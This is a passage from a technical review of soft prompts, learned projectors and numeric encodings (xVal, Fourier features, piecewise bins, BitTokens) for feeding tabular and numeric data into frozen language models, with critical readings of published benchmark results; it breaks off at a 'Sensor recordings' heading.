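Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra vectors before the input text's token embeddings. The vectors start as random values or as copies of real token embeddings. For each training example, the model computes the probability of the correct answer. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each entry of the extra vectors would affect that probability, and the optimiser adjusts the entries to raise it. The model's own weights never change. Five vectors of length 4,096 contain 20,480 trainable numbers, compared with 11 billion weights in the largest model they used.

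At that size, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector worked well. Smaller models did worse, usually needed a longer prompt, and improved when the vectors started as embeddings of the possible answers.

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes a closely related method that learns extra vectors for every layer, not just for the input. When the task was turning tables into sentences, performance peaked with a prefix of about 10 positions. Learning only the input vectors worked much worse. The models had well under 11 billion parameters, which may explain the contrast with Lester and colleagues' best result.

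### Static and input-conditioned prompts

Both methods produce a static soft prompt, which stays the same for every input. Two patients with different blood tests would get identical vectors. The table-to-sentence system could describe different tables only because each table also entered the model as text. With a static prompt, the numbers therefore still go through the tokeniser, and the prompt could at most help the model make better use of the digits.

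Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) tested a static prompt in *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* without giving the model the graph it was asked about. The model was right 83.2% of the time on whether a graph contained a cycle, but 82% of the graphs did contain one. It was right 5.6% of the time when asked how many nodes a graph had.

Their own method, GraphToken, uses a graph neural network to compute soft tokens from each graph. It also leaves out the text description, yet it counted the nodes correctly 99.6% of the time, so the soft tokens must have carried information about the particular graph. That information may have been just the answer, since the graph neural network was trained on correct answers and could have counted the nodes itself. The language model would then only have had to put the total into words.

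Computing a prompt from the input is as old as prompt tuning. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) does this for images. A vision network reduces the image to one vector, and a linear layer maps that vector to *n* × *d* numbers, which form *n* soft tokens of length *d*.

### Training the encoder and projector

For a patient with feature array *x*, encoder *E* and projector *P*, the procedure is:

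```
soft token:      s = P(E(x))
input sequence:  [ s ; e_1, e_2, …, e_L ]
loss:            −Σ_k log p( y_k | s, question, y_1 … y_(k−1) )
```

The vectors *e*₁ to *e*_L are the token embeddings of the question, "Does this patient have diabetes?", and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. If the answer is "No" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.20, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the probability were 0.60, the loss would be about 0.51.

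Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss back through the frozen layers to the entries of *s*, and from there to *P* and *E*. The optimiser changes only the weights of *P* and *E*. After training on many patients, the encoder and projector should produce vectors that lead the frozen model to the right answer.

Training this way requires access to the language model's weights, even though they stay fixed, because the gradient has to pass through them. For the same reason, training 50,000 weights takes much more computation than you would expect for so few weights.

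Systems differ in what else they freeze. Perozzi and colleagues train the graph encoder together with its final projection. Zhuang and colleagues freeze a ready-made encoder and train only the projector, first on general tasks and then on the target task. Other systems also apply LoRA to the language model, which makes it harder to tell whether an improvement comes from the soft tokens or the fine-tuning.

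### Linear layers and small networks

The simplest projector is a linear layer. Suppose a table has 12 numeric features, the model's embeddings have length 4,096, and the features go straight into the projector without a separate encoder. The soft token is then

```
s = x_1·w_1 + x_2·w_2 + … + x_12·w_12
```

where each *w* is a learned vector of length 4,096. That makes 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 weights, plus 4,096 more if the layer adds a bias, a learned vector that is the same for every row. The diabetes patient's five features would need 20,480 weights, exactly as many as a five-vector static prompt. A static prompt inserts its five vectors unchanged, while the linear layer multiplies each one by the patient's value and adds them up.

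One token can easily hold 12 numbers. Simple algebra recovers all 12 features from *s* as long as no *w* is a linear combination of the others, which is almost certain with random starting values. An engineer can also keep the 12 products as separate soft tokens, which takes the same number of weights.

A small two-layer network can also represent thresholds and other nonlinear relationships. The projector in G-Retriever maps a vector of length 1,024 through a middle layer of 2,048 to a token of length 4,096, using about 10.5 million weights.

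Between its two layers, such a network applies a fixed curve to every number, and the choice of curve can erase differences between inputs. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) fed untrained projectors a set of encoder vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.024 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The resulting tokens had a similarity of 0.091 with GELU, a curve common in language models, and 0.987 with the sigmoid, the curve G-Retriever uses. The sigmoid maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, so inputs near zero all come out close to 0.5. The next layer turns this shared 0.5 into a large component common to every token.

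### The Q-Former

A linear layer or small network takes an input of fixed size, but one customer may have bought six products and another sixty. *BLIP-2* (2023) introduced the Q-Former to connect an image encoder to a language model. It turns an input of any length into a fixed number of soft tokens.

It starts from a set of learned vectors called queries, typically 32 of them with 768 entries each. Each query attends to all the input vectors and collects a weighted sum:

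```
T = softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d )·V
```

*Q* has one row per query, and *K* and *V* have one row per input vector, so *T* always has one row per query. After several such layers, a projection maps each row to the size of a token embedding. The queries are the same for every input, like a static prompt, but the outputs depend on the data because the keys and values come from it. In *BLIP-2*, both the image encoder and the language model stay frozen.

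Xu and colleagues used Q-Formers for prices and embedding vectors in their recommender system. They measured how often the model's top five suggestions included the product a customer bought next. Replacing the Q-Formers with small networks lowered this score by 8.5%, 15.9% and 60.3% on three Amazon datasets.

Only the largest drop is convincing, because Xu and colleagues chose the other settings separately for each dataset with the Q-Formers in place. On the beauty products dataset, changing those settings alone moved the score between 0.0370 and 0.0459, and the version with small networks scored 0.0420, well within that range. But on sports products it scored 0.0101, about half the score without soft tokens (0.0205), so a poor projector can make the model perform worse than it would with no projector.

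### What a static prefix does inside one layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a static prefix can change. Softmax computes each attention weight *α_ij* by dividing the exponential of a score, *E_ij*, by the sum of all the exponentials, *Z_i*. A single prefix vector with exponential *E_is* and value vector *v_s* adds one term to that total:

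```
without prefix:  α_ij  = E_ij / Z_i
with prefix:     α'_ij = E_ij / (Z_i + E_is) = (1 − λ_i)·α_ij
                 where λ_i = E_is / (Z_i + E_is)
output:          a'_i  = (1 − λ_i)·a_i + λ_i·v_s
```

The prefix takes a share *λ_i* of the attention and shrinks every other weight by the same factor. Suppose the last token of the patient's prompt gives 0.6 of its attention to the glucose value, 0.3 to the body mass index and 0.1 to everything else. If a prefix takes half of the attention, those weights fall to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so glucose still gets twice as much as body mass index. A static prefix cannot reverse that order within the layer.

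The output moves towards *v_s*, which is the same for every patient. The patient's data affects only how far the output moves. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) contains an earlier version of this formula.

A longer prefix provides several directions, and the mix can depend on the input. But Petrov and colleagues found that the mix hardly changed with trained prefixes, because the split of attention among prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs.

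To test how this affects learning, they trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a learned prefix reached 0%. But when they trained a model on four tasks without indicating which one to do, a learned prefix could make it do any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

A prefix could also get a 40-layer model to combine two skills it already had, sorting a list and adding one to each element, with 93% accuracy. It couldn't teach the model to count how often each element occurs (1% accuracy). LoRA taught a four-layer model to count these occurrences with 92% accuracy, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

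If large language models behave the same way, a static prompt should help with tables only when the model already has a suitable way of combining columns. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether the limits they describe apply to models that large.

### Does the limit hold in deep models?

The formula compares a layer with and without a prefix while its other inputs stay the same. In a deep model, the inputs to later layers change because the prefix shifts the first layer's outputs. The second layer computes its queries and keys from those shifted vectors, so its attention pattern can change. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the same restriction.

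Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, measured this in large language models. Prefixes changed the attention patterns considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, but the models still performed worse than with LoRA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the share *λ* instead. They argue that a long prefix takes attention away from the input, while a long input leaves the prefix too little attention to have much effect. This would be a problem for a prompt with hundreds of table rows. Their method adds the learned part outside the softmax, so it no longer competes with the input for attention, and they report that it beat LoRA by 8.1 percentage points on average. That supports their explanation, but the method also replaces the prefix with a more flexible component, which could account for some of the gain.

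Some theoretical results seem to contradict any such limit. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class, given the right soft prompt. Their prompt makes the network behave like a classical method that predicts a value by averaging known values, with more weight on nearby ones. The prefix vectors act as stored examples, and the new input determines how much attention each one gets.

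This is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' formula, which allows a long prefix to contribute a different mix for each input. But Hsu and Lai calculate their prompt directly, so their proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a prompt for a pretrained model. The prompt may also need very long vectors or very many of them. The stored examples are fixed, so the new patient's values still have to enter some other way.

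### What changes when the token depends on the data

With an input-conditioned soft token, the same formula holds for each patient, but *v_s* becomes *v_s*(*x*). The direction added to the output varies with the patient's features, so the layer receives patient data rather than a constant. The token still can't change the relative attention among the question's words within that layer, but this matters little when the numbers are in the token instead of the text.

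The projector determines what goes into the sequence, but it can't change how the frozen layers process it. If those layers can't weigh glucose against age well, the encoder has to do the weighing and pass on something closer to a finished answer.

### Why the loss may not preserve the data

The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, not on whether *s* still holds the patient's values. About 35% of the patients in the diabetes dataset have the disease, so a constant token that led the model to say "Yes" with probability 0.35 for everyone would bring the average loss down to about 0.65. Keeping the glucose value in the token reduces the loss further only if the frozen layers can use it to predict better.

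Training does even less to make the soft prompt keep the data when the prompt also contains the data as text, as in G-Retriever. The model can then answer from the text, so a soft token that is the same for every input does not increase the training loss. Di Francesco and colleagues found that G-Retriever's soft tokens had become almost identical across inputs, a failure they call token collapse.

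A separate training objective can make the token keep the data. Zhuang and colleagues did this by first training their number projector to reconstruct and add numbers. *BLIP-2* trains its Q-Former on pairs of images and text before connecting it to the language model, so that the queries learn to extract the visual information relevant to the text. For tables, such text would have to mention the actual values, because a description like "a middle-aged patient with high glucose" would not train the projector to distinguish 122 from 130.

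### The length of the vectors

A soft token can contain the right data but have the wrong scale. Most current language models normalise each vector before a layer uses it, dividing it by the typical size of its entries. This removes the vector's length but keeps its direction. If a linear projector has no bias, patients with feature arrays (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) produce tokens that point in the same direction, so the first attention layer receives the same input for both. Adding a bias fixes this, because doubling the features then changes the direction.

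The units of each feature also matter. A glucose reading of 122 is about 176 times as large as a pedigree score of 0.692, so if both columns start with weights of similar size, glucose almost entirely determines the token's direction. Engineers can avoid this by rescaling every column to a similar range before the values reach the projector.

The length also affects how quickly a token changes as it passes through the model. Each layer computes an update from the normalised vector but adds it to the original one, so a long vector turns less than a short one. If an update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the vector, it turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees and a vector of length 57 by only 1 degree. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, found gaps of this size in models that read images. These are average lengths:

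| Model | Text token embeddings | Image tokens after the projector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.08 | 39.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.86 | 56.88 |
| Kimi-VL | 0.85 | 4.78 |
| GLM-4.1V | 0.80 | 4.58 |

In these models, image tokens changed direction more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens did, especially where the gap in length was greatest. Li and colleagues then added a normalisation layer after the projector to match the lengths. This raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on nine benchmarks from 59.0 to 62.0. With Qwen2.5, it lowered two of the five image scores, because scaling the tokens down by a factor of about 100 also shrank the gradients that train the projector. After they corrected for this, all five scores were slightly higher than before the change.

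A mismatch in length doesn't always cause trouble. Ovis 2.5, which builds its image tokens from a learned visual vocabulary, has image vectors of length 64 and text vectors of length 1.38, yet both change at about the same rate. The mismatch is more extreme in G-Retriever, where the part that all graph tokens share is 22 to 97 times as long as an ordinary word embedding. Replacing these tokens with zeros ruined the model's answers, so the frozen model was responding to them, but such a large shared part leaves little room for differences between graphs.

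Trained soft tokens don't need to point in similar directions to word embeddings either. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that image tokens in LLaVA models are nearly perpendicular to text embeddings, and argues that they therefore fit poorly into the language model. This is weak evidence, because two random vectors with 4,096 entries are also nearly perpendicular, and LLaVA models answer many questions about images correctly.

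## How can one number be turned into a vector?

A linear projector multiplies a learned vector by the patient's value, so glucose readings of 122 and 123 get almost the same vector. This encoding is smooth, meaning that a small change in the number makes a small change in the vector. But a network that computes with slight errors may then confuse 122 with 123. An encoding is exact if the network can recover every digit despite these errors. Making an encoding smoother tends to make it less exact, and the available encodings differ mainly in which of these properties is stronger.

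### One direction, scaled by the value

In *xVal*, Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023) replaced every number in a text with the same token and multiplied that token's learned vector *u* by the number's value *x*. They trained small language models from scratch on this input and added an output that produces a number directly.

This method breaks down over wide ranges. Because normalisation removes a vector's length, 3·*u* and 3,000,000·*u* come out identical, and only the sign survives. Golkar and colleagues' models avoid a complete loss because, like GPT-2, they add a position vector *p* to every token. If *u* and *p* have length 1 and are perpendicular, the angle between *p* and the sum depends on *x*:

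```
x = 0.30        16.7°
x = 3           71.6°
x = 300         89.8°
x = 3,000,000   90.0°
```

Small values are well separated, but values in the thousands all look alike. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives −5 to 5 as the usable range.

Rescaling shifts the problem to other numbers. Dividing everything by a million turns 3,000,000 into 3, but 3 and 300 both end up at 0.0°. Taking base-10 logarithms fits small and large numbers into a narrow range, since 3 becomes 0.48 and 3,000,000 becomes 6.48, but the logarithms of 3,000,000 and 3,000,001 differ by only 0.00000014.

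Golkar and colleagues also tried using several vectors, each sensitive to a different order of magnitude:

```
vector for x = Σ_i tanh(x·10^i)·u_i
```

The tanh function levels off at 1 for large inputs. With three vectors (*i* = −1, 0, 1), the number 3 gets the multipliers 0.29, 0.995 and 1, while 3,000,000 gets 1 for all three. With nine vectors, the most tested, 3,000,000 would still get 1 for every vector. The extra vectors hardly improved temperature forecasts and tended to worsen predictions for values outside the training data.

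The main experiment used models with 43.5 million parameters to forecast temperatures at 60 to 90 weather stations. With equal training time, xVal had a mean squared error of 1.51, compared with 1.85 for the best text encoding and 73 for digit-by-digit text. However, a small ordinary network that saw readings from only one station at a time also beat the best text encoding, with an error of 1.57.

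### Close or exact?

Golkar and colleagues also ran a lookup test, in which the model had to find a number in a short dictionary and repeat it. The numbers lay between −3 and 3, and the training data left out those from 0.3 to 0.5. The table compares xVal with two text encodings:

| | Exact to 3 digits | Squared error | Exact, unseen range | Squared error, unseen range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | 91% | 0.021 | 65.7% | 0.38 |
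| One token per number (28,800 tokens) | 99.9% | 0.007 | 34.5% | 0.09 |
| xVal | 6% | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.0035 |

xVal's answers were typically off by about 0.05, so it almost never repeated a number exactly, but it also made few large mistakes and did about as well on numbers it had never seen. The text encodings were usually exact and occasionally far off. Some of xVal's inexactness may come from the way it writes its answers, since its number output is trained to be close and nothing rewards it for getting the last digit right.

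Whether smoothness or exactness matters more depends on the task. Predicting diabetes mostly needs smoothness, because patients with glucose readings of 122 and 123 have nearly the same risk. A model trained on only one of those readings should treat the other similarly. Retrieval, such as repeating a patient's glucose reading, and exact arithmetic both need every digit. Arithmetic also needs the digits in a form that makes the operation easy for the network to learn.

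One of Golkar and colleagues' tests does resemble the diabetes question. They fitted a logistic regression on 500 examples to predict, from each model's internal vectors, whether the first weather station was at sea or on land. The AUC was 0.62 for xVal, 0.60 for one token per number and 0.58 for digit-by-digit text. None is much better than guessing, so the test gives little reason to prefer any of the three encodings.

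### Waves of several lengths

Fourier features represent a number by its position on several circles. As *x* rises by 1, a point goes round each circle *b* times, where *b* is that circle's frequency, and the encoding records the point's two coordinates:

```
γ(x) = [ sin(2π·b_1·x), cos(2π·b_1·x), …, sin(2π·b_R·x), cos(2π·b_R·x) ]
```

Xu and colleagues use this formula for prices, followed by a learned projection to the language model's vector length. With frequencies 1 and 10, it gives:

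| Number | Frequency 1 | Frequency 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | (0.951, −0.309) | (0.000, 1.000) |
| 0.31 | (0.930, −0.368) | (0.588, 0.809) |
| 0.40 | (0.588, −0.809) | (0.000, 1.000) |
| Distance from 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.063 | 0.618 |
| Distance from 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.618 | 0.000 |

The low frequency gives 0.30 and 0.31 similar coordinates, and the high frequency moves them further apart. The numbers 0.30 and 0.40 are exactly one full turn apart at the high frequency, so only their low-frequency coordinates differ. Together, the four coordinates identify any number from 0 up to 1.

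This precision makes the distance between two vectors a less reliable measure of how close their numbers are. Over all four coordinates, the vector for 0.30 is 0.621 away from the vector for 0.31 and 0.618 away from the vector for 0.40, even though 0.31 is the closer number. A learned projection can correct this by giving the high frequency less weight.

Normalisation does no harm here, because each sine and cosine pair has length 1 whatever the number. The lowest frequency determines the range of numbers that get different vectors. With only frequencies 1 and 10, all whole numbers, such as 3 and 3,000,000, would get identical vectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder with 16 periods (the period is 1 divided by the frequency), from 0.001 to 10¹², each ten times the last. The encoder also includes a term based on the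 logarithm for rough size and another for the sign.

Fourier features suit addition better than multiplication. On the frequency-1 circle, 0.30 is at 108° and 0.31 is at 111.6°. Adding the angles gives 219.6°, the position of their sum, 0.61. A network can therefore add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle separately. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication can't be done this way, because the network has to recover the digits, multiply them and encode the result again. Applying the waves to the number's logarithm instead makes multiplication easy but addition hard. Kreitner and colleagues tried to combine the two versions in one model and failed.

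### Bins

Piecewise linear encoding suits columns in a table, where an engineer can inspect the values in advance. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, divide a column's range into *T* bins and give each bin one entry. The entry is 1 if the value lies above the bin and 0 if it lies below. If the value falls inside the bin, the entry is the fraction of the bin it has crossed:

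```
e_t = (x − lower edge) / (upper edge − lower edge)

edges at 40, 100, 120, 140, 200:
glucose 122  →  [1, 1, 0.10, 0]
glucose 123  →  [1, 1, 0.15, 0]
glucose 150  →  [1, 1, 1, 0.17]
```

A linear layer then learns a vector for each bin and adds the vectors up, weighted by these entries. The encoding is smooth and loses no information, although values in a wide bin lie closer together. Unlike a single scaled vector, it lets a linear model give glucose a different slope in each bin, so the predicted risk could rise steeply between 120 and 140 and hardly at all below 100. The bin edges can be quantiles, which put equal numbers of training rows in each bin, or the splits of a small decision tree fitted to the labels. With quantiles, a column that ranges from 3 to 3,000,000 gets narrow bins wherever it has many values.

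Gorishniy and colleagues tested this encoding and Fourier features with learned frequencies on 11 datasets, in networks trained from scratch on each table. These are average ranks (lower is better) for ensembles of several models:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Simple network, plain numbers | 8.5 |
| Simple network, piecewise linear encoding | 5.1 |
| Simple network, Fourier features | 3.0 |
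| XGBoost | 4.6 |
| CatBoost | 3.6 |

Gorishniy and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which boosted trees usually win, so the improvement is impressive. Neither encoding adds information, since both are computed from a number the plain network also received. The benefit must come from making the network easier to train, though they say the exact reason is unexplained. Fourier features did not help XGBoost. Plain networks were also very sensitive to the scale of their inputs. On one dataset, the error was 13.1 with raw numbers, 5.9 after standardising each column to the same mean and spread, and 5.7 after a transformation based on each value's rank.

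### Bins in a language model

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Great on Tabular Prediction* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced TP-BERTa, which adds 256 "relative magnitude" tokens, one per bin, to the vocabulary of RoBERTa, a text model from 2019. A decision tree assigns each value to a bin, and the model multiplies that bin's learned vector by the value. All columns share the same 256 vectors, so bin 200 means "high for this column" whether the column is glucose or age. The vector can jump at the edge of a bin. To reduce these jumps, pretraining includes a penalty that pulls the vectors of neighbouring bins together.

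Yan and colleagues trained one copy of the model further on 101 classification tables and another on 101 regression tables. They then fine-tuned the matching copy separately on each of 145 smaller tables. Across 15 methods and settings, these were the average ranks, with tuned versions of the boosted trees:

| Tables | TP-BERTa | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 classification tables | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
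| of these, only numeric columns | 7.5 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 65 regression tables | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| of these, only numeric columns | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Overall, it performed about as well as boosted trees. Its classification ranks were best on tables that were mostly words, which suggests that much of its strength came from RoBERTa's knowledge of language. A single copy trained on all 202 tables did worse, with average ranks of 8.4 on classification and 6.9 on regression.

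Yan and colleagues also replaced the magnitude tokens with numbers written as text, before any pretraining on tables. AUC fell on 54 of the 80 classification tables and rose on 10. The average fall was 12.45% excluding the 16 tables where little changed, or about 10% if those are counted as zero. The comparison may have put text at a disadvantage, because TP-BERTa uses a single attention layer to condense each column's name and value into one vector before RoBERTa processes the row. If that layer stayed in place, it alone had to combine each number's digits, which an ordinary language model does over many layers.

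*Language Models Are Good Tabular Learners* (Huang, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses piecewise linear encoding, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by a vector for the column's name. On the binary tasks among 76 datasets, its model averaged 87.8% accuracy, against 86.1% for CatBoost and 85.0% for XGBoost. Despite the title, the main version starts from random weights, so these results are evidence that the encoding works in a transformer, but not that it works in a pretrained language model.

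### Sixty-four bits

BitTokens, which Kreitner and colleagues introduced in October 2025, use the format in which computers store most decimal numbers:

```
x = (−1)^s × (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 1023)

3         = 1.5    × 2^1
3,000,000 ≈ 1.4305 × 2^21
```

The sign *s* takes one bit, the exponent *E* takes 11 and the fraction takes 52. Each bit becomes one entry of the vector, either −1 or 1, and the model adds these entries to a learned number vector. The vector of bits always has the same length, so normalisation removes no information. The format covers sizes from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸ with at least 15 significant digits. The encoding also includes the bits of the reciprocal, 1/*x*, which make division easier to learn.

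BitTokens are exact but not smooth. Leaving aside the bits of 1/*x*, raising a glucose reading from 122 to 123 changes one bit, but so does lowering it to 90. Going from 127 to 128 changes eight. A model can learn the value of each bit, but only from data, whereas a scaled vector is smooth from the start.

Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters from scratch on number tasks and ordinary text. The first two rows below give the share of exactly correct answers. The others give roughly the share of 15 significant digits that were right before the first error:

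| Task | Single digits | Groups of three | xVal | Fourier (FoNE) | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the interval a number is in | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.324 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Sort a list | 0.955 | 0.927 | 0.000 | 0.574 | 0.998 |
| Addition | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.092 | 0.809 | 0.989 |
| Multiplication | 0.893 | 0.450 | 0.094 | 0.300 | 0.991 |
| Division | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.093 | 0.275 | 0.989 |
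| Mean of a list (trained separately) | 0.965 | 0.976 | 0.060 | 0.444 | 0.534 |

The first row matters most for predicting from tables, because the answer is a letter and the model only has to read the numbers. Ordinary digit tokens did almost as well there as BitTokens. The large differences appear when the model has to write a number. Kreitner and colleagues also attribute BitTokens' poor score on means to how the answer is produced: a model that writes digit by digit can work it out over several passes through the network, while BitTokens have only one.

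BitTokens' lead in multiplication also depends on the order of the training problems. When Kreitner and colleagues stopped arranging them from easy to hard, the BitTokens score fell from 0.991 to 0.385, below the 0.484 for single-digit tokens.

xVal's scores look disastrous, yet in Golkar and colleagues' own arithmetic tests it came first on expressions with two to four numbers, explaining more than 99.99% of the variance in the answers. The measures reward different things. An answer of 35.6 instead of 35.592 is excellent by Golkar and colleagues' measure but scores only about 0.26 out of 1 by the other. Kreitner and colleagues also used numbers from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, squeezed into xVal's narrow range by a logarithm. In addition, their model marks positions by rotating vectors inside attention. If it adds no position vector to the tokens, normalisation would remove much of what xVal encodes.

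### Keeping the digits and adding the value

In January 2026, Dutulescu and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps all the digit tokens and puts one extra token before them. The extra token's vector summarizes the whole number, so the model has information about the value before it processes the digits. A small network computes this vector from the number's digits, sign and length, so the design doesn't guarantee that the vector changes smoothly with the value.

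When the model writes a number itself, the value isn't available yet, so the model has to predict the extra vector from its internal state. Training it to do so takes two passes per example, which doubles the compute.

They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture (about 124 million parameters in its smallest version) from scratch on 21.9 million problems with numbers of up to seven digits. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.687 with digits alone to 0.724. Accuracy rose from 0.245 to 0.367 on multiplication and from 0.464 to 0.646 on division with fractional answers, but only from 0.660 to 0.682 on addition. It fell slightly on finding remainders, from 0.076 to 0.051. Both models saw the same problems, but the new one used twice the computation, and the comparison doesn't show how much the plain model would have gained from longer training.

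*Speaking Numbers to LLMs* (2026) replaces the vectors of digit tokens with ones built from wavelets, which are short waves that die away at both ends, and leaves all other tokens unchanged. This addresses the lack of order among digits, but each number is still split into several tokens.

### Which encodings can feed a frozen model?

Most of the evidence comes from models trained with the encoding from the start. Ni reports that changes of this kind often can't be applied to pretrained models. The ability to read numbers is easier to add than the ability to write them, because an engineer can compute most of these encodings outside the model and train only a projector.

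| Encoding | What the researchers trained | Use with a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| One scaled vector (xVal) | Whole model, from scratch | Possible for a narrow range, with a fixed vector added |
| Fourier features | Tabular networks, from scratch | Possible through a projector |
| Piecewise linear | Tabular networks, from scratch | Possible through a projector, with bin edges for each column |
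| Relative-magnitude tokens (TP-BERTa) | RoBERTa, on 101 tables for each type of task and then on each new one | Not as designed |
| BitTokens | Whole model, from scratch | Possible for reading; writing needs a new output layer |
| Extra value token | Whole model, from scratch | Possible for reading, but untested |

"Possible" here means only that the vectors would fit. Zhuang and colleagues did encode each number's digits as a list of zeros and ones and feed it to frozen models through a trained projector.

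A number's vector also needs to indicate what the number measures. *HF-SID* (2026), which describes a system for recommending places, points out that a shared projection gives 0.5 the same vector whether it is a rating or a count of visits. The system therefore adds information about each number's type. In a prompt, the column name could provide this information if it is next to the soft token.

Fourier features may have an advantage with frozen models, because pretrained models already represent numbers partly as waves. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that models trained from scratch added less accurately than pretrained ones, and that giving them only the pretrained number embeddings closed the gap. A projector could in principle learn to produce similar vectors. Matching the periods alone wouldn't be enough, because *Convergent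 Evolution* shows that embeddings can have strong waves with a period of 10 and still be too noisy for a linear probe to read the last digit. And if the projector perfectly reproduced the model's own embedding of "122", the soft token would be no better than the text, so any gain would have to come from numbers such as 0.692, which the tokeniser splits and which therefore have no single embedding.

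## Do soft tokens beat written-out numbers?

Soft tokens clearly beat written-out digits on long sensor recordings, where the text version runs to many thousands of tokens. The gains are smaller and less consistent on short inputs such as product prices, and nobody seems to have directly compared the two methods on ordinary table rows. Even the clear gains may not come entirely from the soft tokens, because soft-token systems often get training or information that the text version lacks.

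### Prices in a recommender

Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to predict which product an Amazon customer would choose next. The model turns each customer's history into one vector and each product into another, and the system recommends the products whose vectors have the largest dot products with the customer's. The score is Recall@5, the share of customers whose next product is among the top five recommendations. With about 12,000 to 18,000 products in each dataset, random guessing would score below 0.0005.

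Every version of the system gets a text prompt, and some also get soft tokens. A Q-Former compresses Fourier features into the price tokens. For the embedding tokens, a larger model, Qwen3-4B, reads a longer description of the customer or product, and a second Q-Former compresses that model's vectors. The embedding tokens therefore add information from text that the prompt lacks, processed by a larger model.

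| Recall@5 | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.0415 | 0.0205 | 0.0600 |
| Text + embedding tokens | 0.0439 | 0.0216 | 0.0637 |
| Text + price tokens | 0.0463 | 0.0242 | 0.0557 |
| Text + both, side by side | 0.0423 | 0.0220 | 0.0575 |
| Text + both, mixed first | 0.0459 | 0.0253 | 0.0695 |
| Same, with tokenised prices | 0.0416 | 0.0208 | 0.0623 |
| Short and long descriptions, both as text | 0.0419 | 0.0212 | 0.0625 |

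Price tokens alone raised Recall@5 by 12% on beauty products and 18% on sports products, but lowered it by 7% on toys. Using both kinds of soft token side by side was worse than using the better kind alone on every dataset, and worse than using no soft tokens at all on toys. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds interfere with each other, so they add a small transformer of one or two layers that mixes the soft tokens before they enter the language model. This helped on all three datasets, but it also adds trainable weights, and they didn't test whether adding the same number of weights elsewhere would have helped as much.

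The second-last row bears most directly on tokenisation. Replacing the Fourier features with what the paper calls a "tokenizer-based numerical representation" cut Recall@5 by 9.3%, 17.8% and 10.3%. On beauty and sports products, this removed almost all of the gain over plain text.

However, the tokenised version also scored lower on all three datasets than the version with embedding tokens and no price tokens. If digits were just a poor way to represent prices, the model could have ignored them and matched that version. Adding them made the system worse, possibly because of interference or unsuitable settings.

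Tuning is a problem here, as it was in the Q-Former comparison. Xu and colleagues put the tokenised prices into whichever of six configurations of the mixing transformer had worked best with Fourier features. Averaging the six Fourier scores gives a different picture:

| Recall@5 | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features, best of six settings | 0.0459 | 0.0253 | 0.0695 |
| Fourier features, average of six settings | 0.0422 | 0.0226 | 0.0637 |
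| Tokenised prices, one setting | 0.0416 | 0.0208 | 0.0623 |

Tokenised prices trail the average by about 1.5%, 8% and 2%. Much of the reported gap could therefore come from tuning only one version. The paper has no error bars or repeated runs to help settle this.

It is also doubtful whether the swap compares soft tokens with text. The text prompt lists the customer's five most recent products with their prices, plus the price range in their history, and the product's prompt includes its price. Both versions therefore included the prices as ordinary text, and the swap changed only a second copy. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they built the tokenised copy. If they passed the digits' embeddings through the same Q-Former, both versions used soft tokens, and the experiment compared two ways of making them.

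The price tokens still helped on beauty and sports products, even though Qwen already had the prices in its prompt and had trained on the task, so it probably wasn't making full use of the digits. The gains are modest by the standards of recommender systems, though. TIGER, a 2023 system that represents each product by a learned code, had a higher Recall@5 on sports products (0.0264) than any version in the first table.

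### Sensor recordings

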